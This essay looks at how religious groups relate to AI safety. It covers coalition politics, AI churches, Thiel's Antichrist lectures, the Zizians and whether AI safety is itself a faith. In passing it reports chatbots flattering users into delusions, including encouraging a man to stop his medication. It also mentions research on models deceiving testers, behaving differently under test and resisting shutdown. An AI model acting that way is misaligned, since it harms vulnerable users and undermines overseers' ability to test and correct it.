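- David Zvi Kalman, writing on Jewish thought, thinks it isn't yet clear how the religions differ on AI, but that Jewish AI ethics is doing something distinctive.

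The Buddhist warning would change the goal of alignment. Many developers try to make a model do what its users want, but if constant satisfaction makes people less free, a model that did this perfectly and safely would still harm them. The Muslim writer's demand would add another goal, because a community that had no way to refuse a system would still have a complaint even if engineers proved the system completely safe. The Hindu writer's hopes seem closer to those of the AI companies, so a campaign that presented all believers as wanting to slow AI would misrepresent some of them.

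### Whose religion?

Given these differences, one objection to letting religious values shape AI policy is that somebody has to choose which religion's values to use. A speaker at a Council on Foreign Relations *Religion and Foreign Policy Webinar* raised the same issue with AI researchers, asking, "alignment with whose values?" A law applies to everyone, including people who reject the theology behind it. Christians wrote or led most of the texts in the table above, and most of the religious projects that FLI funds are Christian. Smaller faiths and non-believers therefore have reason to worry that "religious values" will mean the values of the largest churches.

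Religious language can also change how people argue. Carissa Véliz told Scientific American that it can encourage a "tribal mentality" that is harder to reach through reason, and that it gives leaders more power to inspire obedience. Véliz was talking about Silicon Valley, but her concern applies equally to a preacher who says God has appointed a president to guide AI.

The political philosopher John Rawls argued that people with very different beliefs can support the same political principles, each for their own reasons. He called this an overlapping consensus. People don't have to agree on a theology, or even discuss one. Rawls distinguished this from a truce, in which each side gives way only because it is too weak to win. In an overlapping consensus, people support the principles because of their own beliefs, so they should still support them if they become more powerful.

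Supporters of FLI's declaration include the Congress of Christian Leaders, the G20 Interfaith Forum Association and Organized Intelligence, alongside trade unions, Pause AI and the Progressive Democrats of America, according to its website, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). Steve Bannon and the consumer advocate Ralph Nader also endorsed it, according to *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition* (Hardin, 2026). The table gives plausible reasons why three kinds of supporter could back the same principles.

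| Principle | A church's reason | A trade union's reason | An AI safety group's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| No legal personhood for AI | Only humans bear God's image | Employers must remain responsible for what their machines do | A system with rights is harder to switch off |
| No superintelligence until it is safe and the public wants it | Humans should not try to build a god | It could replace most workers | People might lose control of it |
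| No exploitation of children by chatbots | Children have a God-given dignity | Members are parents and teachers | Companies should test products before release |

A poll published on the website of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* found that 69% of respondents agreed with the principle on superintelligence and 9% disagreed. FLI worded the principle and campaigns for it, so the poll may overstate support. Even so, a majority that large must include people of many religions and of none.

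An overlapping consensus makes it easier to add demands than to rank them. The declaration covers all six subjects in the earlier table, but only seven of its 33 principles are in the section on keeping humans in charge. Its signers agree only with the "spirit" of the principles and don't rank them. When Congress offers a strong law on chatbots and nothing on superintelligence, the coalition will have to decide whether to accept, and its members' different reasons for signing will start to matter.

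Coalition members' different reasons for opposing superintelligence could also divide them later. If scientists agreed that a superintelligence would be safe and controllable, and most of the public wanted one, many AI safety researchers would drop their opposition. A Christian who thinks it is wrong for humans to build a godlike machine would still object, and a union might still fear for its members' jobs. Coalition members could prepare by telling one another now which demands they would give up first and what evidence would change their minds.

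### Secular goals are contested too

Secular AI safety also rests on disputed values. Brennan attributes to most people in the field the belief that extinction would destroy nearly all value. Some effective altruists were persuaded to work on existential risk by the view that people who may live thousands of years from now count as much as people alive today. Both are value judgements, not scientific findings. Jones points out that the computer scientist Richard Sutton is open to a "successor species" replacing humans. Someone who wants to keep AI under human control has to say why Sutton is wrong, which requires a judgement about what humans are worth as well as technical knowledge.

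Even the case against autonomous weapons depends partly on values. According to the Council on Foreign Relations webinar, the roboticist Ron Arkin believes such weapons could fight more justly than soldiers because they would not kill out of anger or revenge. Robert Latiff, a retired major general, expects them to be less just. Tests could help show which of them is right about how the weapons would behave, but not whether letting a machine decide to kill is wrong in itself.

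Religious groups have as much right as anyone else to argue about what AI safety should protect, but no special authority on factual questions, such as whether a model can deceive its testers or help someone make a pathogen. An AI safety group can reasonably accept a church's view that children should come first and change its plans accordingly. If the same church says that God would never let an AI system cause a catastrophe, the group should keep testing the system.

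## AI worship, end-times belief and extreme groups

Most of the religious groups described so far belong to established religions, with settled doctrines and some way of correcting a leader who goes wrong. Critics who warn about "AI religion" or "AI cults" usually mean other things, such as a church that worships AI, beliefs that grow out of talking to a chatbot, biblical prophecies applied to AI, or a violent group on the edge of the AI risk community. These have done very different amounts of harm.

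| Type | How it forms | What it asks of people | Reported harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organised AI worship | A founder registers a church | Very little so far | None |
| Chatbot spirituality | Someone talks to a chatbot for weeks, often alone | Time and trust, sometimes a break with family | Delusions and broken relationships |
| End-times readings of AI | A speaker applies prophecy to current events | Agreement and political support | No violence, but opponents become servants of evil |
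| Extreme groups | A small circle leaves a larger community | Homes, friends and income | Six deaths, with criminal cases pending |

### Way of the Future

Anthony Levandowski, an engineer who co-founded Google's self-driving car programme, registered a church called Way of the Future in California in 2015. Its purpose was to promote "the realization of a Godhead based on artificial intelligence" and to worship it. According to *The Churches of Artificial Intelligence* (Valentino, 2024), the church reported no activities, assets, income or spending to the tax authorities between 2015 and 2017.

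Levandowski drafted the bylaws of his AI church, Way of the Future, in May 2017, the day after Uber, then his employer, threatened to fire him for refusing to cooperate in a lawsuit over trade secrets. The bylaws made him leader until he resigned or died. The timing looks suspicious, but Webb Keane, an anthropologist at the University of Michigan, told Valentino that only Levandowski could say whether he was sincere.

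Levandowski told WIRED that people would have no better word than "god" for something a billion times smarter than the smartest human. He wanted a peaceful transfer of power from humans to machines, so the church's goal was close to what AI safety researchers are trying to prevent. He also hinted that machines might treat people as pets or livestock, depending on how those people had behaved. Keane worried about the threat of punishment and about a founder who speaks for the god.

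The church officially dissolved at the end of 2020, according to state and federal records cited in Axios' *Anthony Levandowski's Church of AI has shut down* (2021). Valentino dates the closure a year later, but the records are more reliable. The church gave its $175,172 to the legal defence fund of the NAACP, the American civil rights organisation.

Levandowski revived the church in late 2023 and told Bloomberg that it had "a couple thousand people". Religion Watch repeated the figure from another outlet, so its report isn't independent confirmation. Valentino looked for members a year later and found only a Reddit group with 342 members, including Valentino. Nobody could say whether Levandowski had approved the group. Its moderator declined an interview, saying "it tells me not to speak to the press", and added that "it" did not mean a press team.

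Even if the larger figure is right, the best-known AI church has about as many people as one big suburban congregation, and there is no evidence that they do much together.

### Beliefs that grow out of chatbots

In October 2024 the Reddit group's weekly prayer came from the Infinite Backrooms, an online archive of AI models talking to each other. The passage describes an intelligence that wants to "transcend". A person can now get similar text from an ordinary chatbot, without a founder or a church.

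Reports of people who took such text seriously became common in 2025. Rolling Stone interviewed people whose partners believed ChatGPT had given them a cosmic mission. One woman said it had called her partner a "spiral starchild". The New York Times described a man with no history of psychosis who came to believe he was living in a simulation. ChatGPT encouraged him to stop taking his prescribed medicines and spend less time with other people. Psychiatrists who reviewed press reports that year noticed recurring themes, including spiritual awakening and a belief that the chatbot was a god.

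Researchers and journalists have proposed several mechanisms, which probably reinforce one another. The best supported is that chatbots agree too readily. Developers train them partly on which answers people prefer, and people like agreement. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT because it flattered users too much. Suppose a user asks whether a coincidence could be a sign, and the chatbot praises the user for noticing it. The user returns with a bolder idea, and the chatbot, responding partly on the basis of the earlier exchange, encourages that too. After a few weeks, these conversations may have produced a private theology.

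Isolation matters because a friend would usually interrupt. By sharing transcripts, isolated users can instead find people who hold the same belief. Users post conversations and the prompts behind them, others paste these into their own chatbots, and the similar replies look like independent confirmation. The models may also introduce spiritual themes unprompted. Anthropic reported in May 2025 that when two copies of Claude Opus 4 talked freely, they often drifted into gratitude, cosmic unity and spiritual language.

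There is no good estimate of how many people hold such beliefs, and the closest figures come from AI companies. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. In January 2026, Anthropic researchers published an analysis of about 1.5 million Claude conversations, which found that roughly one in 1,300 had a severe potential to distort the user's sense of reality, for example by confirming a conspiracy theory.

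Neither company was counting religious beliefs. Both relied on automated classification, which makes mistakes, and neither figure shows that a chatbot caused the problem. A few adults in every thousand have a psychotic illness in any year, so some of these users would have been ill anyway. Surveys that ask the same people over time what they believe about their chatbots would be more useful.

Most people affected by chatbot spirituality never join anything, so it is hardly a movement. It still matters to AI safety, because a model that wins approval by telling users they are prophets is pursuing the wrong goal. Churches may notice the problem before researchers do, when a member starts quoting a chatbot as scripture. The Rome interfaith statement of October 2025 calls on people to reject AI systems that replace "human friends, romantic partners, and religious authorities" (quoted in Patheos'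 *AI and Public Theology*, 2025).

### Peter Thiel's Antichrist

Peter Thiel, the billionaire co-founder of PayPal and the data company Palantir, gave four private lectures on the Antichrist in San Francisco in September 2025. In Christian tradition, the Antichrist is a deceiver who gains great power before Christ returns. Transcripts soon leaked. The Nerd Reich's *Peter Thiel says Antichrist ‘Wants a Nobel Peace Prize.’* reports that Reuters, The Guardian and The Washington Post also obtained them and confirmed they were genuine.

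Thiel said that an Antichrist of the 17th or 18th century would have been an evil scientist, but that today's would be "a Luddite who wants to stop all science", SpaceDaily reports. His examples were the climate activist Greta Thunberg and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long argued that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, and whose work Thiel used to fund.

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, follows the theory from the lectures into two essays that Thiel co-wrote for First Things, a conservative religious journal. The argument runs roughly as follows:

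1. People become afraid of a catastrophe, such as nuclear war, climate change or AI.
2. A leader who seems kind and responsible promises to keep them safe.
3. Keeping them safe requires treaties and regulators that cover the whole world, because any country left out could cause the disaster.
4. Whoever controls those institutions can rule everyone.

Thiel calls climate activists and AI safety researchers "legionnaires". In his view, they are helping to build institutions that the Antichrist will use, without realising it. He draws on a 1900 story by the Russian philosopher Vladimir Solovyov, in which the Antichrist is a humanitarian who brings peace.

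The fear in the fourth step is reasonable. A world government strong enough to stop AI development everywhere would be hard to remove if it became a tyranny, and a permanent tyranny is an existential risk. Thiel also thinks that growth depends on new technology and that people in a stagnant economy will eventually fight over existing resources. Anyone who wants a global ban on superintelligence should be able to explain who would enforce it and what would limit their power.

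But the earlier steps don't lead there as easily as Thiel suggests. Countries have agreed to inspect one another's nuclear facilities without creating a world government, and a law that makes companies test their models is a much smaller step. A company that controlled a superintelligence could also rule everyone, a danger that Thiel's argument does little to address. Lichtenberg points out that the theory closely fits Thiel's business interests, since Palantir and many AI companies benefit from light regulation, though that doesn't make Thiel insincere or wrong. More seriously, as Lichtenberg also points out, nobody can negotiate the details of a law with people who think its supporters are working for the Antichrist.

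Interfaith work on AI looks especially suspicious from this point of view. Thiel and his co-author, Sam Wolfe, criticise the Catholic theologian Hans Küng, who thought that peace among nations required peace among religions and a shared ethic. The Faith-AI Covenant and the fraternity appeal addressed to Pope Leo share some of Küng's ambition. Thiel repeated his lectures near the Vatican in March 2026, and Lichtenberg mentions reports that Thiel has since applied the argument to Leo.

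Other Christians have mostly not followed Thiel. According to Baker's *The Church of Silicon*, Yudkowsky replied that authorities from several denominations do not think Thiel's view is compatible with conventional Christian belief. The Lutheran theologian Ted Peters, writing for Patheos, counts Thiel, evangelicals and the Vatican among those sounding a theological alarm, and is grateful to the evangelicals and the Vatican for seeking ethical guardrails on AI. Peters signed the evangelical letter to President Trump, so he is not neutral.

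### One prophecy, opposite policies

Some believers see AI itself as the Antichrist. They can point to the Book of Revelation, where people must worship an image that speaks. The table shows how readers on each side could use the same passages.

| Passage | Used against advanced AI | Used against AI regulation |
|---|---|---|
| A man sets himself up as God (2 Thessalonians 2) | Companies are trying to build a god | A ruler claims the authority to save the world |
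| An image speaks and demands worship (Revelation 13) | People obey a talking machine | People obey a world ruler and whatever speaks for him |
| Nobody can buy or sell without a mark (Revelation 13) | AI systems monitor every payment | Governments monitor every payment |
| People say "peace and safety" just before disaster (1 Thessalonians 5) | Companies promise that their AI is safe | Regulators promise to make AI safe |

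Thiel uses the last passage the way the right-hand column describes. He also complained in his lectures that it has become "quite difficult to hide one's money" and took financial regulation as a sign that a world government was emerging.

To choose between the columns, a reader first has to decide whether AI companies or governments are more dangerous, and that depends on evidence about AI and politics, not on the passages themselves. A campaign that relies on the left-hand column will therefore struggle to answer a preacher who uses the right-hand one.

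One person worried about AI, who was raised Christian but is now agnostic, made a chatbot that claimed to be Jesus so that it would meet a biblical description of the Antichrist. The person wanted the Vatican to warn priests about unaligned AI, and Christians who saw the chatbot to alert their pastors.

A few people liked the idea of reaching Christians, but the Christians who replied were mostly discouraging. One, a Catholic raised as an evangelical, said that such an introduction would have made AI risk seem less credible. Anyone can claim to be Jesus, and many evangelicals have learned to distrust people who match Revelation to the news. This reader also thought it dishonest to manipulate beliefs one doesn't share. Another Christian said that believers who study the end times expect a battle with a very personal Satan, whereas a killer AI would be more like a meteor. A later visitor reported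 that the website connected them to "Jesus, Son of God and not the Antichrist".

The reactions come from a few people in one online discussion, but their objections are good. An AI safety group would do better to ask Christians what already worries them.

### Geoffrey Miller's speech to conservatives

Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, made a more serious attempt to reach the religious right in September 2025. At the National Conservatism Conference in Washington, he argued that superintelligence threatened human survival and much that conservatives value. He presented the people building it as hostile to religion and tradition.

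The speech divided people in AI safety. One critic said it demonised everyone connected with building AI, including much of the AI safety community. Miller had put "rationalists" on a list of groups that want to destroy religion. The rationalist community (people who discuss how to reason better, largely online) produced much of the early work on AI risk, so attacking it seemed an odd way to seek allies for AI safety.

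A defender replied that Miller was attacking the race to superintelligence and that his speech would make it easier for AI safety researchers to talk to conservatives. The defender also thought a culture that regards reckless development as evil might resist it more firmly than one that weighs risks against benefits, since people who only weigh the two can always find a benefit large enough to justify the next model.

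But if AI development is evil, the people doing it may start to look evil too, even those who work on safety inside AI companies. The defender accepted that a movement against evil could cause other harms and would need care, and wished that Miller had appealed to more communities by raising more immediate concerns, such as mass surveillance and huge data centres in rural towns. Speakers can condemn a plan strongly without describing everyone involved as an enemy. The evangelical letter to Trump did this.

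### The Zizians

The worst violence connected with the AI risk community involves a small group that outsiders call the Zizians, after Jack "Ziz" LaSota, whom the authorities describe as its apparent leader. Investigators have linked the group to six deaths. WHYY's *A year after border agent’s killing, 7 Zizians fight criminal charges* describes its members as young, highly intelligent computer scientists who seem to share radical beliefs about veganism, animal rights, gender identity and AI.

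| Date and place | Who died | State of the case |
|---|---|---|
| November 2022, California | Emma Borhanian, a member, during an attack on the landlord Curtis Lind | Two members face charges, with a trial due in January 2027 |
| December 2022, Pennsylvania | Richard and Rita Zajko | Their daughter Michelle faces murder charges and has denied killing them |
| January 2025, California | Curtis Lind | One member faces a murder charge |
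| January 2025, Vermont | The border agent David Maland and Ophelia Bauckholt, a member | Teresa Youngblut has pleaded not guilty to murder |

None of the murder cases has reached a verdict. Prosecutors charged Michelle Zajko only in June 2026, and the district attorney said "We don't have a smoking gun", according to VTDigger (2026). Zajko had earlier written that she and her friends "aren't a murder cult" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). In the Vermont case, where prosecutors are seeking the death penalty, Youngblut's lawyer says evidence contradicts the official account of the traffic stop and shootout (Keays (2026), in *‘Substantial concerns’*). One accused member left a Maryland jail on bail in February 2026, according to Scolforo and Whittle (2026), in *‘Zizian’ cult member marked by beliefs about veganism, animal rights, gender identity*.

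It is also unclear how much AI had to do with the deaths. Lind had sued members for unpaid rent, and he was allegedly killed to stop him from testifying about the 2022 attack. The Pennsylvania district attorney said the motive there was hard to determine. Concern about AI helped bring some of these people together, but no court has found that it led them to kill anyone.

LaSota had ties to AI safety organisations, but the relationship turned hostile. LaSota attended events run by the Center for Applied Rationality, which taught reasoning skills and had close ties to AI safety. Staff became worried and stopped inviting LaSota. In 2019, LaSota and three others were arrested at a protest against the centre.

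The link to organised religion is weaker still. None of these news reports mentions a church, clergy or a god that members worshipped, and "cult" is a word that police and journalists use for the group. The case provides very little evidence about what might happen if Baptists or Catholics campaign for AI laws. It is more useful as a warning about small groups that isolate themselves.

### When urgent belief becomes dangerous

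Many people believe the world will soon end, and very few of them hurt anyone. Scholars of new religious movements have therefore looked for what else the violent groups have in common. The sociologist Lorne Dawson stresses that apocalyptic belief is most dangerous when combined with dependence on a charismatic leader and isolation from outsiders. Catherine Wessinger, a historian of religion, compared groups including Peoples Temple, the Branch Davidians and Aum Shinrikyo. She found that violence often followed a crisis in which members thought outsiders were attacking them or internal failures were about to ruin the group's mission.

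Three cases from an online encyclopedia of new religious movements illustrate the pattern. The encyclopedia has one author and includes groups because they are notorious, so it can't show how often such groups turn violent.

- **Withdrawal:** Efraim, a Dutch group of about 100, expected the end of the world after the attacks of September 2001. Some followers cut off family and friends, and parents took five children out of school. Prosecutors investigated claims that members would kill themselves if the prophecy failed, but the outcome is unknown (Peter (2026), in *Elia Holland (c. 2000)*).
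- **Violence inside the group:** An Italian prayer group's leader said that her dead uncle had told her the world would end on 24 May 1988. That month, members tortured and killed another member whom they thought Satan had possessed (Peter (2026), in *Gruppo del Rosario (1973)*).
- **Rejection of outside help:** The Kenyan preacher Paul Mackenzie condemned schools, doctors and vaccines as well as predicting the apocalypse (Peter (2026), in *Good News International Ministries (2003)*). In 2023 investigators began to find the bodies of his followers in the Shakahola forest, eventually more than 400, many of whom had starved.

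Failed predictions usually have less dramatic results. The followers of William Miller, an American preacher, expected Christ to return on 22 October 1844. When nothing happened, many gave up and the rest split into rival groups, one of which became the Seventh-day Adventist Church. The church now runs schools and hospitals around the world.

*When Prophecy Fails*, published in 1956, is poor evidence for how believers who are left alone respond to a failed prediction. It reported that members of a flying-saucer group began to recruit more eagerly after their prediction failed, and many people have since assumed that failure makes believers more fanatical. In 2025 Thomas Kelly examined the original researchers' papers and found that the group had sought converts before the predicted date and largely abandoned its beliefs soon afterwards. The researchers had also interfered with the group.

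Church campaigns on AI have few of these warning signs. Their members keep their jobs and families, belong to denominations with other leaders, and can lose interest without losing their friends. A schism is a more realistic danger than violence. If a pastor tells a congregation that superintelligence will arrive in 2028 and it doesn't, some members will feel misled and may dismiss the next warning. Organisers can reduce the damage by giving forecasts as probabilities and inviting speakers who disagree.

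The greater danger of violence probably comes from individuals and very small groups, whom no church or AI safety organisation supervises. Before the Vermont shooting, both Bauckholt and Youngblut had reportedly cut off contact with their friends. Friends and pastors can notice this kind of withdrawal, whatever the person believes about AI.

### Is AI safety itself a religion?

People have made this charge for years, often as a joke. Gizmodo suggested that readers who expect AI to kill everyone could join the "MIRI cult", meaning the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded. It suggested another cult for those who think AI can do no wrong. In *Silicon Valley’s Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion*, the humanist chaplain Greg Epstein makes a broader comparison that includes the people building AI. He quotes a teacher who liked to say that there is no God but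 "never said there wouldn't be one in the future".

Similarities between AI safety and religion prove little about whether the dangers of AI are real. AI safety scenarios can include the arrival of an all-powerful being, the end of the world and, if things go well, something like paradise. Some effective altruists give a tenth of their income, as many Christians do. But warnings about nuclear war, which concern weapons that exist, also describe the end of the world.

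A better version of the charge is about how people come to hold their beliefs and whether anything could change them. Many people in AI safety live, work and socialise with others who share their views, and some would lose a salary or friends if they changed their minds. Their central prediction is hard to test. If AI kills everyone, nobody will be left to confirm it, and if it doesn't, believers can say that their warnings worked or that the danger is still to come. They can also justify almost any sacrifice by multiplying a small chance of disaster by an enormous number of future lives, much as Pascal argued that even a small chance of heaven was worth betting on.

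AI safety researchers have a good reply to the part about testing. The prediction depends on smaller claims that people can check now, such as that models behave differently when they detect signs of a test, or that they resist being shut down. Some of these claims could have turned out false. Researchers publish the experiments, and critics who don't share their worldview can repeat them. The case also doesn't have to depend on future lives, as the earlier comparison with a malaria charity showed.

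The reply is weaker on the social pressures. An experiment can show that a model can deceive a tester without showing that a superintelligence would escape control, but a close community can easily treat the first as proof of the second. People in the field could answer this part of the charge by writing down in advance what evidence would make them less worried and continuing to employ and befriend colleagues who become less worried. The same test is fair for AI developers who promise that superintelligence will cure every disease.

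Alliances with churches will give more material to critics who call AI safety a doomsday cult. They could use a photograph of an AI researcher beside a bishop, and a letter that credits God with a president's role in AI would be even more useful to them. But critics usually accuse atheists of turning AI into a substitute god. Bishops and rabbis already believe in God, so they are unlikely to want a substitute, and the Rome statement tells believers not to worship AI. Their support suggests that people can fear uncontrollable AI without belonging to the subculture that first wrote about it.

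A pastor who says that humans should not build a god is speaking from a faith that listeners can accept or reject. An AI safety researcher who repeats the line without believing it gives up the main defence against the charge that AI safety is itself a faith, which is that the field's conclusions rest on evidence anyone can examine.
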